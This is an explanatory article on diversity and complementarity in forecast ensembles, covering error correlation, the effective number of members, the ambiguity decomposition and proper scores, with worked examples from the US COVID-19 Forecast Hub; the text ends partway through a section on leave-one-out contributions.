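# Diversity and complementarity in forecast ensembles, and why a few model families dominate

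## What is a forecast ensemble, and what does diversity mean in it?

A forecast ensemble is a single forecast made by combining several forecasts of the same quantity. Meteorologists, climate scientists, economists and epidemiologists all use them. The idea goes back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true figure (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). Combining forecasts helps when their errors partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on how the forecasts differ. This difference is usually called "diversity", though people use the word in several senses.

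The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is an example of a forecast ensemble. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020 to collect forecasts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022), over 90 teams from universities, companies and government agencies, along with some individuals, had submitted forecasts from 110 models by May 2022. Any team that used the required file format could join, with no restrictions on the data or code behind its forecasts. In a typical week, 37 models forecast deaths. The Hub combined the submissions into one weekly forecast, which the CDC used in its public communications.

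### Forecasts, errors and ways to combine them

A forecast is a quantitative prediction that people can later check against the outcome. A point forecast gives one number. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution over possible outcomes, often as a list of quantiles. For deaths, the Hub asked for 23 quantiles, ranging from the value that the forecaster thought the outcome had a 1% chance of not exceeding to the value it had a 99% chance of not exceeding. The *error* of a point forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, and *bias* is the average error over many occasions. A forecaster who is 20 too high every week has a bias of 20 and no other fault, and a user who noticed could subtract 20.

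Each forecast in an ensemble, or the model behind it, is called a *member*. The simplest way to combine members is the mean, which gives each the same weight. A weighted mean gives some members more influence, usually those with a better record. The median takes the middle forecast. If five members forecast 90, 100, 105, 110 and 1,000 deaths, the mean is 281 and the median is 105.

Such outliers do occur. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, show forecasts for Ohio from February 2021, after a spike in the reported data, that lay orders of magnitude apart. The Hub had moved from the mean to the median in July 2020. It later added a version that took a weighted median of the ten members with the best recent scores. (In a weighted median, the members at or below the chosen value hold at least half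 the total weight.)

*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) describes a further choice for probabilistic forecasts, between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the members' 10% quantiles, then of their 20% quantiles, and so on. A linear pool averages the probabilities that the members give to each possible outcome. Suppose two members forecast normal distributions, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Both methods give a forecast centred on 110. The quantile average has a standard deviation of 7.5, while the pool's is about 12.7, because the pool includes the disagreement between the members as further uncertainty about the outcome.

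### Scores

Comparing forecasts requires a penalty for being wrong. Five penalties are common, and lower values are better for all of them in the form given here.

| Score | Kind of forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | One number | The square of the error |
| Brier score | Probability *p* of a yes-or-no event | (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not |
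| Log score | Probabilities or a density | Minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to the actual outcome |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | Full distribution of a number | The squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step at the outcome, summed over all values |
| Weighted interval score (WIS) | Quantiles | A weighted average of the median's absolute error and, for each prediction interval, its width plus a charge if the outcome falls outside |

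*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the interval part of the WIS with a forecast that gives a 50% chance to the range from 40 to 60, when the outcome is 30. The width of the interval adds 20 to the score. The outcome misses the interval by 10, and the penalty for a 50% interval is four times the distance, so the miss adds 40, for a total of 60. With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS comes close to the CRPS.

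*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews *proper* scores, for which forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score, log score, CRPS and WIS are all proper, but proper scores can still disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is better. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compares a wide forecast centred on 60 with a narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The wide forecast gets a slightly better log score (9.37 against 9.69) because it gave the outcome a little more probability. The narrower one gets a better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles lay closer to 190. A finding that diversity helped under one score may therefore not hold under another.

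### Three things called diversity

Members can be diverse in their *predictions*, meaning that they give different values for the same quantity. A common measure of this is the *ambiguity*, the average squared distance of the members' forecasts from the ensemble mean. Forecasters can compute it before they know the outcome.

Ensemble members can be diverse in their *errors*, meaning that their errors do not rise and fall together over many occasions. The usual measure is the error correlation, ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1 and can be computed only after the outcomes are known.

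The models in an ensemble can also be diverse in their *methods and data*. One epidemic model may simulate how infection passes through a population while another extrapolates the recent trend.

Researchers have not agreed on one meaning of diversity. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes dozens of proposed measures, with general agreement only for the case where predictions are combined by a plain mean and scored by squared error. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026), a study of the European counterpart of the US Hub, used two separate measures, the type of model and the numerical distance between predictions. It suggested that similarity of error patterns might be a more meaningful measure.

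On a single occasion, diversity in predictions and diversity in errors are the same. All members are forecasting the same outcome, so two members' errors differ by exactly as much as their forecasts do. The two kinds of diversity can differ only over a series of forecasts. Here is an invented example in which three members forecast weekly deaths. A and C run the same epidemic simulation on different data, and B is a statistical model.

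| Week | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 130 | 90 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 140 | 150 | 170 | 130 |
| 4 | 110 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Mean squared error | | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Forecasts can differ in their predictions and still have errors that rise and fall together. A and B are 20 apart every week, and so are A and C, so the two pairs are equally diverse by any measure of distance between predictions. But B is always A plus 20, so their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), and averaging them gives a mean squared error of 200, which is worse than A alone. C is too low whenever A is too high, and vice versa (ρ = −1), and the average of A and C is exactly right in all four weeks.

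Using different methods does not guarantee diversity in predictions or in errors. The pair with different methods has errors that move together, and a neural network that reproduced A's forecasts exactly would add a third method but no diversity in predictions. Members that share a method can also make different errors. Wood and colleagues cite the observation that random starting values are often enough to give neural networks partly independent errors.

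Conversely, an error correlation below 1 implies that the predictions differ somewhere, but the difference may be small. If A and C were each wrong by one death instead of ten, ρ would still be −1, but their forecasts would be only two deaths apart.

Combining A and C lowers the error because their errors offset each other, which is called *complementarity*. B is *redundant* alongside A because, once a user has subtracted B's bias, it supplies nothing that A does not. A *model family* is a group of models that have similar errors because they share methods, data, code or training. Wang and colleagues note that members would ideally fall on opposite sides of the truth, as A and C do, but that this rarely happens because forecasters use similar methods and train their models on overlapping information.

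### Better than what?

Whether an ensemble is an improvement depends on the baseline, and studies of diversity use at least four. The mean of A and B has a squared error of 200. Suppose that B had the best record in the preceding months.

| Yardstick | Its squared error | Is the mean of A and B better? |
|---|---|---|
| The average member of the pair | 300 | Yes |
| The best member, known only afterwards (A) | 100 | No |
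| The member one would have picked beforehand (B) | 500 | Yes |
| The equally weighted mean of A, B and C | 56 | No |

The average member is the easiest benchmark for an ensemble to beat. The squared error of the mean forecast is never higher than the average squared error of the members, a result that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in the 1990s. Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite this result to explain why all ensembles work, although it covers only squared error combined with a plain mean. It doesn't hold for the median, for example. If three members forecast 0, 10 and 10 and the outcome is 0, the median's squared error is 100, while the members' average is about 67.

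Comparing an ensemble with its average member also overstates the value of diversity. The mean of A and B and the mean of A and C each beat their average member by 100 points, although the first ensemble is mediocre and the second is perfect. The gain depends only on how far apart the members' predictions are, regardless of whether they differ because of useful disagreement or because one member is badly biased. Adding a worse member could even increase the gain, as long as its predictions were far enough from the others'. I would not put much weight on a claim for diversity that rests on this comparison alone.

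The best member in hindsight is much harder to beat, but an ensemble can be useful without beating it. In the evaluation by Cramer, Ray and colleagues, the Hub's ensemble had the best overall score for deaths. Yet for any given week and place, some member nearly always did better, and the ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model.

However, users can't know in advance which member will score best. In July 2021, only one of the Hub's models predicted rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. A few weeks later, Ray and colleagues report, the same model had the worst score because it kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade. A user who had switched to it because of its July score would have done badly. For someone choosing between an ensemble and a single model, the fair comparison is between the ensemble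 and the member they would have picked based on past scores.

The relevant baseline for redesigning an existing ensemble is an equally weighted ensemble of all its members. It requires no past data or judgement about which members are good, and it is hard to beat. Wang and colleagues describe a "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should in theory be superior. Becker and colleagues found, in hindsight, small groups of models that beat the full European ensemble, but choosing members by their recent scores did not reliably identify such groups in advance.

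### Ensembles of opportunity

Each week, the Hub consisted of whichever teams had the means and interest to submit forecasts. Climate scientists call such a collection an *ensemble of opportunity*, and Tebaldi and Knutti discuss how hard it is to interpret one when the models depend on each other. Becker and colleagues apply the term to collaborative epidemic forecasts.

The number of members in such an ensemble is a poor guide to how much independent information it holds. Of the 28 models that Cramer, Ray and colleagues evaluated, 24 used reported case counts, so an error in those counts could affect most of the ensemble at once. The models' forecast errors might still differ, since teams may correct for a reporting problem in different ways.

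Suppose two more teams in the invented example adopt B's method and submit forecasts identical to B's, so that the ensemble consists of A, C and three copies of B. The squared error of the mean rises from 56 to 180. The squared error of the median rises from 100 to 500, because the middle forecast is now B's every week. A median protects against a few stray members, but not against a family that makes up more than half of the ensemble.

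## How much can averaging gain, and what do shared errors cost?

Identical copies of one model share all their errors, but ensemble members' errors are usually only partly alike. A formula gives the error that remains after averaging. It assumes that the members are unbiased, that their errors have the same variance σ² (which is the mean squared error when there is no bias), and that every pair of members has the same error correlation ρ.

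### Averaging correlated errors

The error of the mean forecast is the mean of the members' errors, so its variance is the variance of the sum of N errors, divided by N². The variance of a sum includes each error's own variance, which contributes Nσ² in total. It also includes a covariance of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different members. Adding these and dividing by N² gives:

Error variance of the mean = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

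If ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/N, so the average of four members has a quarter of the variance of one member. If ρ is 1, the variance stays at σ² no matter how many members are averaged. For values in between, the same formula can be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N. Only the second term shrinks as N grows, so the variance can never fall below ρσ², however large the ensemble.

This floor exists because the members share part of their error. Each member's error can be treated as the sum of a common part, with variance ρσ², that is the same for all members, and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², that is independent across members. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by N.

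Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use the same split to study language models that answer true-or-false questions. They prove that a floor exists there too, even with an unlimited number of equally accurate models and the best possible rule for combining their answers. By their formula, models that are each right 80% of the time would still give a wrong combined answer about 14% of the time at a correlation of 0.6, and about 6% of the time at 0.3. (The correlation in their formula is between hidden normal variables that determine when each model errs, which is not quite the correlation between the mistakes themselves.)

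Negative correlations would remove the floor, but the errors of many members can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. A variance can't be negative, so the formula implies that ρ is at least −1/(N − 1). Two members can reach −1, as A and C did in the invented example of weekly deaths. For 28 members the limit is about −0.04, although at that limit their errors would still cancel completely.

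### The effective number of members

The average of n independent members has a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance of the actual ensemble and solving for n gives the *effective number of members*:

Effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

This is the number of independent, equally good members that would reduce the error variance as much as the actual ones do. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ.

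| Error correlation ρ | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 28 members | 100 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 28 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, five members are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding 95 more raises that number by only 0.2. Even with a weak correlation of 0.1, 100 members are equivalent to about nine independent ones.

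Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They focused mainly on errors with a joint normal distribution, which they thought was a reasonable approximation in practice. They found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when the dependence is positive.

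Variance is in squared units, so averaging reduces a typical error by less than the table may suggest. The root mean squared error is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number. Halving it takes four independent members, and if ρ is above 0.25, no number of members is enough.

In real ensembles, the correlation differs from pair to pair. If the members' variances are equal, the formula still gives the exact variance of the mean when ρ is the average over all pairs. But the average correlation is little help in deciding which members to add. Suppose an ensemble has 12 members in three families of four. Errors have a correlation of 0.9 within a family and 0.2 between families, which makes the average 0.39 and the effective number 2.3. One member from each family would already give an effective number of 2.1, so the other nine add very little. Adding one member of a fourth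 family to those three, again with a correlation of 0.2, would raise the effective number to 2.5, which is higher than with all 12 members from the original three families.

### Why shared bias survives

The calculation so far assumed unbiased members. If they have biases, the bias of the mean forecast is the average of those biases. The mean squared error of the mean forecast is then the square of that average plus the variance given by the formula. If all the members are too high by the same amount, the mean forecast is too high by that amount.

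Suppose each member has a bias of 10 and an error variance of 400. One member alone has a mean squared error of 100 + 400 = 500. Averaging 28 such members with uncorrelated errors reduces this to 114, of which 100 is squared bias. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces it only to 346.

Biases in opposite directions cancel, which is an argument for mixing model families. Wood and colleagues compare ensembles of different families with ensembles from a single family, whose members differ only through chance in their training. In a single-family ensemble, the bias of the mean is no smaller than that of the typical member. Mixed families can have different biases, and the squared bias of the mean is then lower than the members' average squared bias by the variance of the biases. For example, with biases of +10 and −4, the average squared bias is 58 and the squared bias of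 the mean is 9.

Their experiment with house prices in California shows the limit of averaging within a single model family. They averaged 30 regression trees (models that predict by sorting cases through a series of yes-or-no questions), each trained on a different random sample of the data. For trees of unlimited depth, the mean squared error was 0.30, of which about 0.28 came from bias. Averaging had already removed nearly all the variance, so adding more trees of the same kind could have reduced the error very little.

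However, different families can be wrong in the same direction. In the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, Cramer and colleagues found that models generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Whether this counts as shared bias or correlated error depends on the period measured. Suppose every model is 20 too low for five weeks and then 20 too high for five weeks. They all have a bias of −20 over the first five weeks, but over all ten weeks they have no bias and their errors are perfectly correlated. Averaging the models doesn't reduce the error in either case.

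The usual correlation coefficient subtracts each member's average error, so using it to measure ρ misses any constant bias the members share. Two models that are both 20 too high on average may have uncorrelated errors. Their effective number would then be two, which overstates how much averaging can help, because averaging leaves the shared bias of 20 in place.

### The ambiguity decomposition

The variance formula describes errors over many occasions. A different result applies to each single forecast and involves only the members' errors and how far apart their forecasts are. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived it for ensembles of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, but the algebra is not specific to networks.

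Take one member's error and split it at the ensemble mean. The error equals the distance from the member's forecast to the mean, plus the distance from the mean to the outcome. Squaring this produces the square of each distance and a cross term, which is twice their product. Now average over the members. The distances from the mean add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is that the average squared error of the members equals their average squared distance from the mean, which is the ambiguity, plus the squared error of the mean. Rearranged:

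Squared error of the ensemble = average squared error of the members − ambiguity

The same holds for a weighted mean if the weights are positive, sum to one and also apply to both averages on the right.

Here are three invented sets of forecasts for an outcome of 10.

| Forecasts | Ensemble mean | Average squared error of members | Ambiguity | Squared error of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 13 | 10 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0 |
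| 11, 12, 16 | 13 | 13.67 | 4.67 | 9 |
| 8, 9, 19 | 12 | 28.67 | 24.67 | 4 |

The forecasts 11, 12 and 16 are 8, 9 and 13 with three added to each, so the ambiguity is the same, and the ensemble is worse because its members are worse. The forecasts 8, 9 and 19 have over five times the ambiguity of 8, 9 and 13 but also make a worse ensemble. Replacing 13 with 19 raised the ambiguity by 20 and the average squared error of the members by 24, so the ensemble's squared error rose by 4. More diverse predictions lower the ensemble's squared error only when the average member error rises by less than the ambiguity does.

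The members' accuracy alone is also not enough to judge an ensemble. The members of the last ensemble have more than twice the average squared error of those of the middle one, yet their mean is closer to the outcome.

Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, write the ambiguity as a weighted sum of squared differences between pairs of forecasts. For three equally weighted members, it is the sum of the three squared differences, divided by nine. For forecasts of 8, 9 and 19, the squared differences are 1, 100 and 121, so almost all the diversity comes from the 19. They point out that if two combinations have the same average member error, the more diverse one has the lower squared error. They then conclude that more diversity leads to better accuracy, without the condition that average member error is the same.

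Krogh and Vedelsby's own test shows that the two effects can easily offset each other. They trained five neural networks on 200 examples of a square wave, a function that jumps between two values. In some runs they withheld a different set of 40 examples from each network, expecting this to make each network less accurate but to raise the ambiguity by more. The ensemble's error was about the same as when they withheld nothing. In other versions of the experiment, withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it.

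Wood and colleagues trained ensembles of small neural networks and ensembles of large ones to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed with each other much more, but the large ones were so much more accurate individually that they made the better ensemble.

Forecasters can calculate the ambiguity before they know the outcome, and the members' average squared error must be at least that large, because the ensemble's squared error can't be negative. So if the members disagree widely, they can't all be nearly right. Agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, though, because they may all be wrong.

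This is also why ambiguity cannot replace error correlation. For unbiased members with equal variances, the expected ambiguity is σ²(1 − ρ)(N − 1)/N. Twenty-eight members with a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.6 have an expected ambiguity of 38.6. So do 28 members with a variance of 400 and a correlation of 0.9. Both ensembles show the same expected disagreement, but the expected squared error is 61 for the first and 361 for the second.

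### Bias, variance and covariance

Ueda and Nakano combined the effects of bias and correlation in a single formula in 1996. They were interested in how a model's predictions vary with its training data, but the same algebra works for errors over a series of forecasts. For an equally weighted mean:

Mean squared error of the ensemble = (average bias)² + average variance / N + (1 − 1/N) × average covariance

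The average covariance is taken over all pairs of different members. If the biases are zero, all the variances are σ², and all the covariances are ρσ², then the expression becomes the formula at the start of the section.

In the invented example of weekly deaths, A, B and C had biases of 0, 20 and 0, and each had an error variance of 100. The covariance was +100 for A and B, and −100 for each of the other pairs. The bias, variance and covariance terms are 44, 33 and −22, and their sum before rounding gives the ensemble's mean squared error of 56. Most of this error comes from B's bias, and subtracting that bias before averaging would reduce the error to 11.

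As N increases, the variance term shrinks towards zero and the covariance term grows towards the full average covariance. So as an ensemble grows, the accuracy of its individual members matters less and how their errors move together matters more. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, express the best level of diversity as a trade-off between bias, variance and covariance.

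Suppose an ensemble can be built from either of two kinds of unbiased member. The more accurate kind has an error variance of 100 and an error covariance of 60 between members. The less accurate kind has a variance of 130 and a covariance of 40. Averaging two members gives a mean squared error of 80 for the more accurate kind and 85 for the less accurate kind. With three members, the less accurate kind has the lower error, at 70 against 73, and with 28 the gap widens to 43 against 61.

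Wood and colleagues observed a similar crossover in ensembles of decision trees that vote on which digit an image shows. A random forest, which adds randomness to how each tree splits the data, did worse than an ensemble of ordinary trees when the ensembles were small, and better when they were large. A finding that some source of diversity doesn't help may therefore hold only for the ensemble size tested.

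### What changes under other scores

The formulas above need squared error and a mean. They therefore cover the Brier score, if the ensemble averages the members' probabilities. For other scores, Wood and colleagues asked whether the ensemble's expected loss still equals the average bias, plus the average variance, minus a diversity term that doesn't depend on the outcome. (They define bias and variance differently for each score.)

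The decomposition holds for several scores, but each requires its own way of combining forecasts. For the Poisson loss, which is often used for counts, the combination is the geometric mean. For the log score, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. The decomposition requires these combinations, but Wood and colleagues do not claim that they forecast better.

The log score shows what changes when the combination doesn't match. Suppose two members give an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97. Their rescaled geometric mean is about 0.90, while their ordinary mean is 0.835. The improvement in the log score over the average member is:

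| Combination | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled geometric mean | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.013 | 0.553 |

With the geometric mean, the gain from disagreement is the same whatever the outcome, so a user can calculate it in advance. Wood and colleagues prove that the gain with the ordinary mean is never negative, but its size depends on the outcome. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, a study of language models that forecast world events. They combine probabilities with an ordinary mean, but cite Wood and colleagues to say that their ensemble's gain under the log score matches the disagreement between its members.

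Absolute error has no such decomposition. In the table of three invented ensembles, 8, 9 and 13 had the same ambiguity as 11, 12 and 16, so averaging reduced the squared error by 4.67 in both. Averaging reduces the absolute error only in the first. The members 8, 9 and 13 are wrong by 2 on average, and their mean is exactly right. But 11, 12 and 16 are wrong by 3 on average, and their mean is also wrong by 3. Under absolute error, averaging helps only if the members fall on both sides of the outcome.

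Diversity can do harm when categorical answers are combined by majority vote. An ensemble of three is right when two members are right, but when only one is right the ensemble is wrong, which is worse than its members' average accuracy of one third. Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of diversity depends on the true answer, however such answers are combined.

These limits matter for the epidemic hubs, which often combine forecasts with a median and score them with absolute error or the WIS. The ambiguity decomposition doesn't apply there, so researchers have to measure any benefit from diversity.

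### Estimating the cost for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) argue in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* that epidemic ensembles gain little because their members make similar errors. They illustrate this with figures from Cramer and colleagues' evaluation of the Hub's death forecasts. It reports each model's mean absolute error relative to that of a baseline that repeats the latest weekly count, so 1 means the model did no better than the baseline, and lower values are better. The ensemble scored 0.66, the best single model 0.67 and the median model 0.87.

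Dudley and Eisenberg imagine 28 weak but unbiased models, each with a relative error of 0.95. They correctly say that averaging uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance by a factor of 28. But they then divide the mean absolute error by 28, which gives 0.03, or a 97% improvement on the baseline. If the distribution of errors keeps roughly the same shape, mean absolute error scales with the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. It should therefore fall by a factor of √28, or about 5.3, to 0.95/√28 ≈ 0.18, an improvement of 82%.

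Independent models would still do far better than the 0.66 the Hub achieved, so the correction doesn't change the main argument. A more realistic estimate uses the average error correlation of about 0.6 that Dudley and Eisenberg measured among the Hub's case forecasts. With 28 members, that gives an effective number of 28/17.2, or about 1.6. The typical error then falls by a factor of √1.6, or about 1.3.

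| Assumptions | Ensemble's error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Dudley and Eisenberg's calculation, 0.95/28 | 0.03 |
| Members at 0.95, uncorrelated errors | 0.18 |
| Members at 0.95, correlation of 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Members at 0.87, correlation of 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Observed by Cramer and colleagues | 0.66 |

Starting from the median model's 0.87, the formula comes close to the observed result. The match is partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases between July 2020 and December 2022, while the accuracy figures come from forecasts of deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Errors in death forecasts may well have had a different correlation. A correlation of about 0.56 would reproduce 0.66 exactly.

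The 28 models that Cramer and colleagues scored include the ensemble itself and the baseline. The ensemble combined a larger, changing set of models, with about 41 submitting each week in 2021. For most of the period it took the median of their forecasts, but this makes little difference to the estimate, since a median would score about 0.69 if errors were normal with a single shared component.

The choice of a typical member matters more. Two of the 26 other models had relative errors above 2, which raised the group's average to about 1.02. Starting from 1.02, the formula gives 0.80. The median model is arguably a better starting point for an ensemble that takes a median and so largely ignores extreme forecasts, but the formula doesn't determine which to use. It also assumes unbiased members, but the Hub's models shared a tendency to lag behind each wave. Dudley and Eisenberg acknowledge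 that averaging cannot remove shared biases.

The estimate is more useful for comparing ways to improve such an ensemble. If the 28 members have a relative error of 0.87 and their errors have an average correlation of 0.6, adding any number of similar members would lower the ensemble's relative error from 0.68 to 0.67 at best. Keeping 28 equally accurate members but reducing the average correlation to 0.4 would lower it to 0.56.

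## How can we tell what one member adds?

A forecast hub that wants a lower average error correlation has to find out which models would help. Some measures compare the members with each other, by the distance between their predictions or the correlation between their errors. Another measure is a member's *marginal contribution*, which is the difference between the ensemble's score with and without that member.

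### Distance between predictions

For point forecasts, the usual distance is the squared difference between two members' forecasts, averaged over many occasions. Both members forecast the same outcome, so on each occasion the squared difference also equals:

First member's squared error + second member's squared error − 2 × the product of their errors

A large distance can therefore mean that the errors offset each other, or only that one member is poor. In the invented example of weekly deaths, B and C were both at a mean squared distance of 400 from A. For C, this was 100 + 100 + 200, with the 200 added because A's and C's errors had opposite signs. For B, it was 100 + 500 − 200, and most of it came from B's bias.

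A common measure of the difference between two probability forecasts is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log-score penalty that someone who believes one probability should expect from reporting another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two forecasts' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their mean. It is 0 for identical forecasts and about 0.69 for forecasts of 0 and 1. Unlike squared distance, it gives more weight to differences near 0 or 1. It is about 0.005 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, but about 0.026 for forecasts of 1% and 11%.

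Aitchison and colleagues used this divergence to compare language models on 113 questions. They describe models with a small divergence as highly correlated, by which they mean that the models' predictions are correlated. The divergence doesn't depend on the outcomes, so it can't show whether two models' errors offset each other. For example, adding random noise to a model's forecasts would usually increase its divergence from the others and make its forecasts less accurate.

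Distance also doesn't measure the errors that members share. *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* (Lahiri and Sheng, 2010) splits economic forecasters' errors into individual and common shocks. Total uncertainty is the forecasters' disagreement plus the variability they expect from future common shocks. Disagreement alone is a reliable guide to uncertainty only if that variability is small or stable, which depends on the forecast horizon and how stable the economy is.

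### Error correlation and the shared outcome

Error correlation is calculated from the outcomes as well as the forecasts. The usual version, Pearson's, is the covariance of two members' errors divided by the product of the errors' standard deviations. It leaves out any constant bias the members share, whereas the average product of their errors includes it. Pearson's coefficient also doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so a model whose errors are ten times as large as another's can have the same correlation with the rest.

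A less obvious problem is that the unpredictability of the outcome adds the same error to every forecast. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5, and two forecasters each report 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each forecaster's error is the gap between 0.5 and the outcome, which has a variance of 0.25 and is the same for both, plus the forecaster's own noise, which has a variance of 0.01. The two errors therefore have a covariance of 0.25 and a variance of 0.26 each, so their correlation is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96.

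At that correlation, the effective number of members is only 1.02. This is accurate for the total squared error, which averaging lowers from 0.26 to 0.255. But no forecaster could have got below 0.25, and averaging halves the 0.01 above that minimum.

The error correlation would be high however the two forecasters' noise was related:

| Correlation between the forecasters' noise | Error correlation | Squared error of the average | Removable part left |
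|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the noise cancels exactly) | 0.92 | 0.2500 | None |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.2550 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.2575 | 75% |
| 1 (identical forecasts) | 1 | 0.2600 | 100% |

A high error correlation therefore doesn't by itself prove that a member is redundant. In this example, the errors of perfectly complementary forecasters would still have a correlation of 0.92.

Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, proved a general version of this result. He treats each forecast error as an unpredictable shock, common to all forecasters, plus an individual error. As the variance of the shock grows, the correlations between forecasters' errors all approach 1, but the weights that minimise the combination's squared error stay the same. He also points out that forecasters can appear to be herding when they are not, because a large shock leaves all their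 forecasts on the same side of the outcome even if those forecasts are spread evenly around the best possible one.

In Elliott's simulation, one of three forecasters was much more accurate than the other two, and the best weight for it was 0.75. He increased the standard deviation of the common shock from 1 to 7, which by his formula raises the error correlation between the best forecaster and either of the others from 0.35 to 0.95. The average estimated weight stayed at 0.75, but the benefit of using the estimated weights shrank. When the standard deviation was 1, the plain mean had a squared error 26% higher than the weighted combination. When it was 7, the plain mean was about 2.5% better, because the remaining gain from weighting was smaller than the error added by estimating the weights. So members with highly correlated errors may still differ in useful ways, but those differences can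 do little for the total score.

Part of the error that models share comes from the unpredictability of the outcome, which no model can remove. Another part may come from avoidable mistakes, such as relying on the same faulty data, and a model that avoided them would improve the ensemble. Error correlations can't separate the two parts, so the average of 0.60 that Dudley and Eisenberg found among the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's case models doesn't show how much a more diverse set of models could have lowered it.

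Questions with fixed answers avoid this ambiguity. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines estimates of quantities that already have a definite value. Errors had a correlation of 0.59 between two different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. No future event could have caused these correlations, so the models shared mistakes. By contrast, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three language models on 568 forecasting questions, and concludes that they amount to a single forecaster with noise. But forecasters with independent noise could produce the same figure if the events had a true probability of 0.5 and the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.27.

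### Clusters of errors

With many members, a list of pairwise correlations is hard to read, so researchers often group the members. Dudley and Eisenberg used agglomerative clustering, which starts with each model in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. With three clusters, the average correlation within a cluster was 0.82, and with four it was 0.91. They concluded that the Hub's case models belonged to only a few distinct families.

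The high correlations within clusters are weaker evidence than they look, because the method groups highly correlated models by design. Splitting the models into more clusters also tends to raise these correlations, so the rise from 0.82 to 0.91 doesn't show that there were four families rather than three. The many weak or negative correlations between clusters are stronger evidence. If the models' errors had only unpredictable outcomes in common, and all the models had forecast the same weeks, every pair should have been positively correlated.

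However, the models did not all forecast the same weeks. Dudley and Eisenberg required only that a model have a year of forecasts in common with at least one other, which produced some odd results. Errors in the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) model were positively correlated with those of the US Army Corps of Engineers' model and negatively correlated with those of Columbia University's models, although the Army's and Columbia's errors were strongly correlated with each other. Some of the apparent families may therefore reflect when the models were active.

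When the researchers relaxed their rules on submission times, they had up to 58 models. Even with 20 clusters, one cluster contained 14 similar models, with an average correlation of 0.86. Clustering doesn't show which of the 14 to keep, or whether any of them improves the ensemble.

### Leaving one member out

Marginal contribution answers that question more directly. For a score where lower is better, the leave-one-out version is:

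Contribution of a member = ensemble's score without the member − ensemble's score with all members

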